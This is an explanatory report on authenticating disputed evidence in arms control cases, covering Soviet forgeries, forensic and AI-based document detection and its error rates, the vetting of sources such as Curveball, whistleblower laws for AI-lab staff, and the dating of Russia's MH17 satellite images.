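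Exposure seems to have had much less effect on people who already believed a forgery, or on outlets that wanted to print it. *De Nieuwe* ignored NATO's denial in 1978. In September 1982, after 15 years of exposures, three Finnish doctors with no known communist ties wrote to their country's largest newspaper as though the holocaust papers were authentic. Detected forgeries rose from 4 in 1980 to 12 in 1983, which might reflect better detection, more forging or both. Schoen and Lamb found no systematic surveys of foreign opinion before and after the group's work.

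### How far to trust the American record

Most of this evidence comes from the US government, which was the target of the forgeries and a party to the dispute over missiles in Europe. It had an interest in blaming Moscow for anything embarrassing. Kux himself had met political appointees who confused ordinary Soviet propaganda with deception.

Defectors from three communist services support the general account. Laszlo Szabo, a Hungarian officer who defected in 1965, testified that the Soviets controlled his service's disinformation. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak officer who left in 1968, described how forgers prepared documents. He also admitted helping to write *Who's Who in the CIA*. About half the names in the book belonged to real CIA officers, so it mixed true and false information, much as the holocaust papers did. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major, ran active measures in Tokyo until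 he defected in 1979, and said that five officers there worked on them full-time. He depended on the CIA after defecting, which is a reason for caution, but his account fits those of Szabo and Bittman, who had left other services more than a decade earlier. All three had defected before the Haig letter surfaced in 1982, so none of them could have seen it being made.

An official finding that documents are genuine can be wrong even when the accusation they support is true. In 1918 the US government published 68 documents purporting to show that Germany had paid the Bolsheviks, with a report by two scholars who judged most of them genuine. Some were probably forged, as Manning suspects, but German files that became available after the Second World War showed that Germany had indeed financed the Bolsheviks.

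The evidence that the weapons forgeries were fake is stronger than the evidence of who made them. Anyone could check some of the errors against genuine letters, but the State Department conceded in September 1983 that it sometimes could not tell whether the KGB or an allied service had carried out an operation. The marked letter comes closest to proof of origin, but it traces the forgery only as far as Prague. Manning's account of the letter also draws on Romerstein, who set the trap.

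## Forensic examination of documents, and whether it catches AI-generated ones

The IAEA had only electronic copies of the Niger papers. An examiner with a paper original can investigate who wrote on it, how old the ink is, which machine printed it and what else lay on top of it. Some of these questions can be answered from the sheet alone, without any records from the accused government.

### Tests on a paper original

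A forensic document examiner compares the suspect document with known samples and looks for physical traces of how and when somebody made it.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | On a scan or photocopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Whether the writer of the known samples probably wrote this too | Who composed the text | Works in part, without pen pressure |
| Signature | Whether someone signed fluently or drew the name slowly | Whether the signer ever saw the text above it | Shape only, and a forger may have pasted in a real signature |
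| Ink | The earliest date that ink was on sale; for ballpoint, sometimes whether it is less than about two years old | The exact date of writing | Lost |
| Paper | The earliest date a mill could have made it | When someone wrote on it | Mostly lost |
| Indentations | What someone wrote on the sheet above | Who wrote it | Lost |
| Printer or typewriter marks | Whether two pages came from one machine | Who used the machine | Sometimes survive |

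In 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* published what it believed were Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had accepted them, partly because some of the supposedly genuine samples used for comparison came from the same forger. Government scientists then found a whitening agent in the paper that mills did not use until the 1950s. But paper and ink can establish only the earliest date a document could have been made, so a forger with old blank sheets can pass the paper test.

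Indentations in paper can reveal a false document even when nobody disputes who wrote it. An electrostatic test, which makes faint grooves visible, cast doubt on police interview notes in the case of the Birmingham Six, whom an English court had wrongly convicted of bombings. The Court of Appeal freed them in 1991.

A scan records what a page looks like but not its chemistry or its grooves, and it hides the joins between pasted parts. When the KGB altered a circular from an American firm, a handwriting examiner would have been right to call the signature genuine, even though the document was not. Some clues can survive copying. Nobody signs in exactly the same way twice, so a signature that matches a known one line for line is probably a copy. Many colour laser printers also add tiny yellow dots that encode a serial number and the time of printing, and these can still be readable in a scan.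 In 2017 readers decoded the dots on a scan of a leaked US intelligence report published by the news site The Intercept.

### How often handwriting examiners are wrong

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test so far of practising examiners. In the test, 86 examiners compared pairs of handwriting samples as digital images and chose among five answers, from "written" by the known writer to "not written". When two different people had produced the samples, 3.1% of answers were "written" and 4.8% were "probably written". When one person had produced both, 1.1% were "not written" and 2.1% were "probably not".

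The more dangerous mistake in a compliance dispute is to attribute a stranger's writing to the official whose name is on the page. Examiners made this mistake more often when the handwriting was similar, and the rate reached 8.7% for definite answers about twins. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 definite mistakes of this kind, and the examiners had rated most of those comparisons as easy. An examiner's own test record is therefore worth asking for, and the examiner's statement that a match was obvious is weak evidence that it is correct.

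Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that the 3.1% error rate is too low. Excluding the answers in which examiners reached no conclusion raises it to 3.6%. Also counting "probably written" as a mistake raises it to 8.2% by his arithmetic, although the study's own percentages imply a little over 9%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners use "probably" to signal weaker evidence. The higher figure is the better one for anyone acting on an examiner's report, unless the minister reading it will keep the word "probably" in mind.

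None of these rates covers skilled imitation, because the volunteers wrote naturally and the test included no signatures. *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, cites an unpublished Australian trial in which examiners judged signatures. They were right 91.5% of the time when they declared a signature forged and 98.2% of the time when they declared one genuine. Both figures depend on how many forgeries the trial included, so they do not apply to a bundle of leaked papers.

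### Examining a file

Metadata are the details that software stores with a file, such as the author's name, the creation time and the program used. Anyone can edit them with free tools, so plausible metadata prove little. A contradiction is more useful, such as a letter whose metadata list a 2019 scan date and scanning software released in 2024. A PDF may also contain an earlier version of its text, because some editors append changes to the file instead of rewriting it.

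Fonts can help date a document, as paper can. In 2017 a London laboratory told Pakistani investigators that a trust deed dated 2006, from the family of Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, was in Calibri, a font not commercially available until 2007. However, test versions had circulated earlier, so the font's commercial release did not set a firm earliest date for the deed.

Examiners also look for areas of an image that were processed differently from the rest. The common JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail in small blocks, and a patch pasted from another image may have lost its detail differently. A forger who copies a digit from elsewhere on the page also copies the specks around it, leaving the same specks in two places. *ForensicHub* (2025), a collection of forgery tests, lists other document edits, such as splicing in text from another page, printing new text and erasing. Its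 most widely used document set, DocTamper, has 120,000 altered training images and no unaltered ones. A tool's score on such a set measures how well it finds edits in altered documents, but not how often it would wrongly flag a genuine one.

Ordinary saving and sending destroys much of this evidence. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a method in which the issuer hides a watermark in a page so that software can later locate any altered field. On clean files it scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly flagged areas. The score fell to 0.32 after light JPEG compression (quality 90) and to 0.14 at quality 70. A ministry could mark its own archive this way, or sign documents digitally, but neither helps with a stolen letter that nobody marked or signed.

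Email is a partial exception. Many mail servers attach a digital signature to each outgoing message, and anyone who has the complete message and the server's public key can check it. A forwarded copy or a screenshot usually loses the signature, so an examiner should ask for the original message file.

### Detectors for generated text

Software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text has a poor early record. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it in July 2023. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by foreign learners of English as AI-written. Most officials whose letters feature in arms control disputes also write in a second language or have their letters translated.

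Commercial detectors have improved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one of them, Pangram, rarely mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on longer passages. But leaked memos are often short, and a forger can reword AI-generated text or run it through a translator.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could not settle whether a letter is forged, because officials now draft real letters with language models and a forger can type a false one by hand. Finding that a model wrote the text is still a reason to ask the supposed author how the office drafts its letters.

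### Detectors for document images

An image detector faces the same objection less often, since a ministry rarely has reason to generate a picture of its own letter. But the detectors perform badly on documents. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected genuine receipts, invoices, books and other papers and made some 27,000 AI counterparts with 13 generation methods. Half of the items in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. Nine existing detectors averaged between 51% and 70%. On documents from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine scored between 47% and 51%.

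Detectors struggle with documents partly because most of a page is blank. They usually inspect a crop from the centre of the image, while the traces of generation in a document tend to lie around dense text. Fu and colleagues trained a detector on documents and had it inspect the densest text, which raised average accuracy to 85%. Its accuracy was still only 61% on photographed documents that Google's Nano-Banana-2 had edited.

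Detectors did worst on files that had never been on paper. One detector, SICA, scored 8% on such files after an AI model had edited some of them. With equal numbers of genuine and edited files, a score that low means it wrongly flagged at least four in five genuine files. This is probably because designers train these tools mainly on camera photographs, so the tools misclassify crisp digital pages as artificial.

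*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, 95.8% accuracy for its own detector on images from GPT-Image-2. But that test was not specific to documents, and Fu and colleagues did not include the detector among their nine.

### Asking a multimodal model, or a person

Multimodal models, general AI models that accept both images and text, can check a document's content as well as its appearance. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 935 receipts generated with OpenAI's models and 300 genuine ones, with instructions to check the sums, the address and the appearance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet caught 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the genuine receipts. xAI's Grok 4 caught 99.9% of the fakes but is useless for this purpose because it also flagged 90.3% of the genuine receipts.

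Arithmetic errors exposed most of the fakes, because the image generator drew plausible prices that did not add up. A forger can avoid these errors with a spreadsheet. When the researchers discounted detections that rested on arithmetic alone, Claude's combined score fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, because wrong addresses and visual flaws remained as clues, though these would also be easy to fix by hand. The corresponding author works for a company that sells fraud detection, and all the fakes came from one company's models.

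Detection is much worse across a wider set of generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four other multimodal models on the kinds of photographs people submit in civil disputes, such as those of damaged goods and receipts. The models never flagged a genuine photograph, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and only 5.9% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They did better on receipts, where the best model was right 90% of the time, probably because receipts contain text to check. The 136 untrained people in the same study made the opposite mistake, judging 51% of the genuine receipts to be fake.

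People with relevant experience may not do much better when the forger starts from a real file. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to change the names and account numbers in 47 real financial PDFs, producing 134 forgeries. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know the files had been altered, returned 132 judgements. Only 14 cited a real sign of editing, always a mismatched number. Some reviewers also complained of odd-looking backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same backgrounds. The reviewers caught 9 of 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of 78 whose numbers conflicted solely with another file in the bundle, a check that software can do in seconds. The study is tiny, had no genuine files for comparison and comes from the same vendor as the receipt study.

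Identity papers are harder to fake than a ministry letter, which has few of the security features and little of the fixed structure that a forensic check relies on. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested several public image generators and found that they copied the surface appearance of identity papers but not the features used in forensic checks.

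A forger can also print a fake and scan it, or photograph it on a screen, which gives the new file the traces of a real scanner or camera. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides a test set for detecting this, with 497 genuine photographs of receipts and 804 photographs of receipts on screens. Fu and colleagues left screenshots and reproduced documents for future work. Until someone tests detectors on such documents, a "no AI found" result on a rescanned letter deserves almost no weight.

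### Why most flagged documents can be genuine

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 documents, 20 of them forged, and a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents. The detector flags 18 forgeries and 49 of the 980 genuine documents, so 73% of the 67 documents it flags are genuine.

The 5% produces many false alarms because there are far more genuine documents than forgeries. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests above, again assuming 20 forgeries in 1,000 documents.

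| Who or what judges | Forgeries caught | Genuine documents wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged document is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example detector | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet (Zhang and colleagues) | 97.2% | 7.0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.7% | 2.3% | 42% |
| Grok 4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 99.9% | 90.3% | 2% |
| DDA, best of six image detectors in a pilot test (Fu and colleagues) | 59.4% | 5% | 20% |
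| Untrained people looking at receipts (Tan and colleagues) | 70.9% | 51.3% | 3% |

Claude catches more forgeries than Gemini but does worse here, because it also flags three times as many genuine papers. When Grok 4 flags a paper, the probability that the paper is forged stays at 2%.

The share of documents that are forged matters as much as the detector. If half of the documents that arrive anonymously about a rival's weapons are forged, 95% of those the example detector flags will be forgeries, and so will nearly one in ten of those it clears. Nobody knows the real share for such documents, so an examiner should report the detector's two error rates and show what they imply for different shares.

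Tan and colleagues found that people's errors had little in common with the models' errors, while the four models tended to fail on the same pictures. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes, so asking four chatbots is not much better than asking one.

### What courts are doing

In US federal courts, a party offering a document needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has worked on a proposed Rule 707, which was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It would apply when a party openly presents output as machine-generated without an expert witness, and would require that output to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule would not help against forgeries, because a forger would not disclose that a machine made the evidence.

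The other draft, Rule 901(c), does deal with deepfakes. A party challenging an item would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee published Rule 707 but held this draft in reserve. Neither rule was in force in late November 2026, and under the normal timetable Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to make reasonable efforts to verify evidence before offering it.

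Under the reserve draft, an unsupported claim that evidence is a deepfake does not shift the burden, a rule that inspectorates could sensibly copy. Judges can also act without new rules. In September 2025, a California judge dismissed a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after the plaintiffs submitted an AI-generated video of a supposed witness.

The IAEA's Board and the Security Council have no such rules of evidence. The International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, admits almost any evidence and decides later how much weight to give it. In Qatar's territorial case against Bahrain, Bahrain challenged 82 of Qatar's documents as forgeries. Qatar hired its own experts, who disagreed among themselves about the physical evidence, and in 1998 it announced that it would no longer rely on any of the 82. That took about a year of argument between specialists, even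 though the documents were on paper.

### What an examiner can still answer with only a file

With only a digital file, an examiner usually can't establish who signed a letter, how old it is or which machine produced it. Detection software can classify the letter as AI-generated or not, but it is wrong too often to decide a dispute. It is more useful to check whether the dates, sums, names and reference numbers agree with each other, with the rest of the bundle and with records the forger could not see, and whether the file contains anything that did not exist on its supposed date. As with the Niger papers, a contradiction is stronger evidence of forgery than a clean result is of authenticity.

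An examiner can firmly establish whether someone has changed the file since it left its author only if an earlier copy, a hash or a digital signature exists. The examiner may therefore learn most by asking the source for the original email, the native file or the sheet of paper. A refusal is weak evidence of forgery, because a real insider may have had time only to photograph the pages.

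## Vetting defectors, walk-in sources and whistleblowers

Investigators often have nobody to question about an anonymous file. They can question a human source, but they may have nothing to examine except the person's account. The source may be a defector, who has left the accused state; a walk-in, who approaches a foreign government unasked; or a whistleblower, who reports on an employer. Any of them may be a fabricator. The best-documented fabricator in an arms control dispute is Curveball, whose story helped the United States make its case for invading Iraq.

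### Curveball's story and the route it took

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified papers, traces how his story reached the CIA. Alwan told it to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The BND shared it with the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which passed it to the CIA. Alwan spoke in English and Arabic, the BND wrote its reports in German, and the DIA translated them into English. The CIA never obtained the original transcripts.

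Alwan claimed to be a project manager who had helped design mobile plants for making germ weapons, according to *CURVEBALL Background*, a memo by the DIA's director (Jacoby, 2005). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that he had described a project to build seven of them. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, he also said that one unit had been producing since 1997 and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The DIA issued almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001.

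Even what Curveball claimed is in dispute. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with the accident story. The officials spoke after the war, when the BND had reason to stress its caution, but the translations may also have added to what he said.

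In the 1990s American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. The October 2002 estimate said with "high confidence" that it had them, largely because of Curveball's account. The estimate attributed its claim about mobile plants to several sources, although the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. It also called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but other readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness's account "has been corroborated by other sources".

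The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence of mobile germ-weapon plants. In February 2011 Alwan admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented them and said he had wanted to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

### Who was warned

The table lists the main warnings before Powell's speech. Tyler Drumheller ran the CIA's European division, which dealt with the BND.

| Date | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
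| May 2000 | The only American official to meet him before the war noticed a bad hangover, and good English that the BND had said he lacked | CIA officers and weapons analysts, informally; in writing only on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The BND called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA officers and weapons analysts, but no other agency |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used | Weapons analysts, who set it aside |
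| April 2002 | Another foreign service believed much of his reporting but found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators | CIA weapons analysts |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative said privately that he might be a fabricator, according to Drumheller | Drumheller, who says he told his superior's office and the weapons analysts |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station reported that the BND could not verify his story | CIA headquarters |

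Drumheller says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person shortly before Powell's speech, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin doesn't remember the meeting, and it isn't on his calendar. Drumheller says he also raised the problem with the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet agrees that they spoke but says he only wanted a phone number. Tenet also says the BND representative later denied calling Curveball a fabricator, and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose claims nobody could verify.

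McLaughlin's best argument is that officers who were sure of their doubts should have issued a formal notice in October 2002, and nobody did. In Drumheller's favor, his deputy, Margaret Henoch, argued against Curveball at a heated meeting on 19 December, and emails record her objections. The head of CIA operations remembers Drumheller telling him, around the time of the speech, that he had raised the matter with McLaughlin.

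The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that the doubts about Curveball reached McLaughlin in some form, perhaps without the details, and found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them. It noted that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the agency. A memo summarising the December meeting gave five reasons to believe Curveball and played down Henoch's case.

Drumheller admitted that he had at first thought the BND's warning "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had other sources. The head of operations thought analysts should judge Curveball. The DIA agreed, and described itself as a mere "conduit". The analysts had checked whether the machinery could work, so no office had taken responsibility for vetting Curveball himself.

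### The source from the Iraqi National Congress

In February 2002, representatives of the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group, brought another defector to the DIA. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war* names him as Harith. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors, which seemed to confirm Curveball's story. His DIA debriefer found that some of his information seemed accurate, but much of it appeared embellished and somebody had apparently coached him. He passed a lie-detector test, according to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*, but the DIA decided he was unreliable.

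In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice, a message telling other agencies to disregard a source, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. The report didn't name him, so readers had to remember the notice and recognise him as its subject. The New York Times (2004) found that his reports also omitted his link to the INC, and that such omissions were standard practice. By July analysts were using his report again, and it went into both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew of the notice attended two review meetings for the speech without realising that one passage came from this source.

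American agencies had repeatedly warned that the Iraqi National Congress (INC) would use them to promote its agenda, according to a Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2006). The CIA's review found that INC sources had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, and it found no sign that the group had directed Curveball. These findings cover only information that reached the intelligence agencies. Paul Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, in *Arms Control Today*, reports that the INC also listed officials in the offices of the defence secretary and the vice president as recipients of its information, a channel that the Senate report did not examine.

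### Six steps for vetting a source

1. **Meet the source directly.** The BND refused, saying that Curveball would not speak to Americans. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he couldn't explain the wall in the satellite images. An agency that can't get a meeting should at least insist on recordings or transcripts in the original language. The CIA asked for transcripts only 12 days before Powell's speech.
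2. **Prove that he had access to what he describes.** Curveball said that his office began the secret programme in 1995. His supervisors later said that they had dismissed him that year, the supposed designers had never heard of him, and travel records showed that he was abroad when the 1998 accident supposedly happened. Most of this was out of reach before the war, so his access should have counted as unproven.
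3. **Look for a motive.** Curveball wanted asylum, and the INC wanted an invasion. Honest defectors want asylum too, so a motive alone proves little. It is more telling if the story changes with the reward. Henoch noted that Curveball's reporting improved markedly over time and declined once he had the equivalent of a green card.
4. **Test details that he could not have read.** American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, which showed only that he understood the engineering. The layout of the site was a better test, and he failed it. Analysts then suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. Someone should write down beforehand what result would count against the source.
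5. **Seek corroboration that does not depend on him.** Of the three supporting sources, one took back his story in October 2003 and another was the INC's man. Satellite images did confirm buildings that Curveball had described, but as Henoch argued, this proved only that he had been there. In 2003 the CIA even showed him photographs of two captured trailers, and he recognised parts of them. The trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. Confirmation from the source himself is the simplest form of circular reporting.
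6. **Recall every report if he fails.** The CIA had the travel records in January 2004 but recalled Curveball's reports only in May. Managers worried about how a retreat would look and were waiting for the search in Iraq to finish. The DIA never recalled the report of the source who took back his story.

The commission called the DIA's failure to even try to validate Curveball "a major failure in operational tradecraft". It also doubted that such a broad conclusion should have rested almost entirely on one man whom American intelligence had never questioned, even if there had been no reason to distrust him.

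By March 2005 the DIA had begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with a warning attached. The commission complained that the agencies still could not trace which finished papers had relied on a bad report. A 2007 directive then required analysts to cite their sources and describe what affects the reliability of those sources. The DIA's reform would probably have kept the INC's source out of Powell's speech, but it would not have stopped Curveball, because nobody had issued a warning about him.

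### When the doubted source is telling the truth

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes when he defected to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors had reason to be wary because Iraq had lied to them for four years with his help. They did not publish the interview, and the press did not obtain a transcript until weeks before the 2003 invasion. In the meantime, American officials cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq had hidden. The Iraq Survey Group's findings later confirmed his main claim.

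His defection also prompted Iraq to hand over documents. A 2006 CIA review, summarised by Paul Kerr, judged that Iraq was genuinely trying "to come clean", though it also wanted to save face. The documents showed that Iraq had misled the inspectors, who responded with more intrusive inspections, and Iraq later stopped cooperating. By 2002 CIA officials were treating years of fruitless searches for mobile plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well, and under that reasoning a truthful denial can't count in anyone's favour.

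Too much suspicion can also harm the source. The CIA suspected that Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, was a Soviet plant, and confined him for more than three years. An internal review cleared him in 1968 and the agency later employed him, though some officers never accepted the conclusion. Nosenko had exaggerated his rank, as honest sources sometimes do. A false detail should reduce trust in a source most when the source's access depends on it, as with Curveball's account of an accident.

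### An insider from an AI laboratory

Suppose an engineer says her employer is secretly training a model larger than a treaty allows. She can prove her job more easily than Curveball could have proved his. An email from her work account may carry the company's digital signature, and former colleagues can confirm who she is without alerting the employer. But working there does not prove that she had access to the training run. Her questioner should ask which parts of it she worked on and when, and separate what she saw from what colleagues told her.

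Generative AI weakens the test of technical plausibility, which impressed the CIA's analysts. Anyone can now ask a language model for a fluent, technically sound description of a training run, so plausibility should count for very little. It is better to ask about unpublished details that someone else can check, such as the date of a power failure or the position of a new cooling unit. The questioner should also meet the source in person, since a forger can fake a face on a video call. Any records the source brings need separate checks.

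A source's motive may be impossible to settle. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies, and outsiders can hardly tell who is right. A source is somewhat more credible if she risks a loss by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. His refusal is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere source can still be mistaken about what a computer cluster is doing.

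Testing a whistleblower's story can expose her. A laboratory can give each team a slightly different copy of a document, as Herbert Romerstein did with his letter, so an inspectorate should never show the accused laboratory her copy or quote from it. The inspectorate can also put the same questions to many employees at several sites, so hers is one interview among dozens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests limiting such interviews to a narrow, agreed scope, mainly to protect secrets. It also says that better lie detection might make interviews more reliable. The INC source's test result is a good reason not to rely on current methods.

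*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. An engineer in a state laboratory may need both, but the CIA thought Curveball was after asylum too. One remedy is to make protection depend on a source's proven access and honest cooperation, whether or not the information supports the accusation, so that the source gains nothing by exaggerating.

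### Whistleblower laws for AI staff in 2026

The laws now in force protect employees from their employers, but they do not offer asylum.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, the law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over an AI system. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees may report such dangers as well as breaches of the law, and can take critical failures directly to the authorities. These protections cover only people whose contracts fall under California law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower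 Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

Connecticut's rules followed on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), and use the same computing threshold. They forbid developers from punishing two groups. The first is anyone who counts as a whistleblower under Connecticut law, and the second is employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks and have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An engineer who only keeps the chips running may know best how large a training run is, but probably falls outside the second group and would have to qualify for the first.

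New York's attorney general invited AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law already covers dangers to public health and safety, and AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that wording to other legislatures. In the European Union, a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI includes whistleblower protections, and METR gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

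The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors who report dangers or security weaknesses. He tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

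A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further. It would void any contract that stops people from reporting dangerous AI work and set up confidential channels to an international body. It would also allow inspections of suspected sites "upon credible information". The October 2002 estimate also described Curveball as credible, so an inspectorate with this power would need to state in advance which of the six steps a source must pass.

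## Checking pictures that a state releases: Russia's MH17 satellite images

A satellite image is easier to check than a defector's story, because somebody else may have photographed the same place. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Four days later Russia's defence ministry released six satellite images that it said implicated Ukraine. An examiner would check a picture of a missile site in an arms treaty dispute in the same way as these images.

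### What the ministry showed

The ministry said that Ukraine had deployed three or four battalions near Donetsk with Buk launchers, tracked vehicles that fire anti-aircraft missiles. It asked why Ukraine needed them there when the separatists it was fighting had no aircraft. The pictures supposedly showed a launcher leaving its base and two launchers appearing in a field within range of the airliner's path.

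The last column of the table gives the dates that Bellingcat, a group that investigates from public sources, later worked out.

| Picture | Ministry's date | What the ministry said it showed | Bellingcat's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 July, 11:31 | A launcher near Luhansk | Not examined |
| 2 | 14 July, 11:40 | Radars at a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk | Before 2 July |
| 3 | 14 July, 11:40 | A launcher at the same base | 31 May to 17 June |
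| 4 | 17 July, 11:32 | The launcher gone from the base | 1 to 18 June |
| 5 | 17 July, 11:32 | Two launchers in a field near the village of Zaroshchenske | No later than 14 July |
| 6 | 18 July, 11:39 | The launchers gone from the field | No later than 15 July |

The missile hit MH17 at 16:20 local time, almost five hours after the time on Picture 5. So even if Picture 5 were authentic, it would show only that Ukraine had launchers in a position to fire.

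According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service (2020), the ministry also reported at the same briefing that a Ukrainian fighter had been near MH17. Russian statements then focused on the fighter until the second half of 2015. When Dutch accident investigators provisionally concluded that a Buk had hit the airliner, Russian officials went back to blaming a Ukrainian Buk.

### Dating a picture from the ground

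Ukraine's security service called the pictures fake on 30 July 2014, but Ukraine was the accused party. Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense*, published in May 2015, compared them with dated images of the same places on Google Earth.

The best clue at the base was a parked vehicle that leaked fluid. There was no pool beside it on 30 May. Picture 3 shows a small pool, Picture 4 shows a larger one, and the Google Earth image of 19 June shows an even larger one. The ministry's two pictures were therefore taken between those dates, Picture 3 first. Vegetation and soil marks pointed to the same weeks.

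Bellingcat then raised money from its readers to buy an image of the base from DigitalGlobe, an American satellite imagery company. The image was taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July. The ministry never said whether the 11:32 it gave for its own picture was Kyiv or Moscow time, which differed by an hour, so the two pictures should be either 24 or 36 minutes apart.

Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists differences between the ministry's pictures and Digital Globe's image of the same day. The launcher that the ministry said had gone was still in the yard in Digital Globe's image, though it could have driven away in the 24 minutes between the two. But other vehicles in the ministry's pictures were also in different places, and their positions matched images from April and May. The ground cover differed too, and it could not have changed in 24 minutes.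 The ministry's pictures showed large patches of worn grass that were missing from the images of 2, 17 and 21 July and almost identical to those of 30 May. Picture 3 showed vegetation that was gone by 2 July.

Checking shadows, another standard test, would not have helped much here. Shadows can expose a false time of day or season, but the midday sun is nearly as high in mid-July as in early June. A vehicle three metres tall would cast a midday shadow only about 10 centimetres longer in mid-July, too small a difference to measure in such an image.

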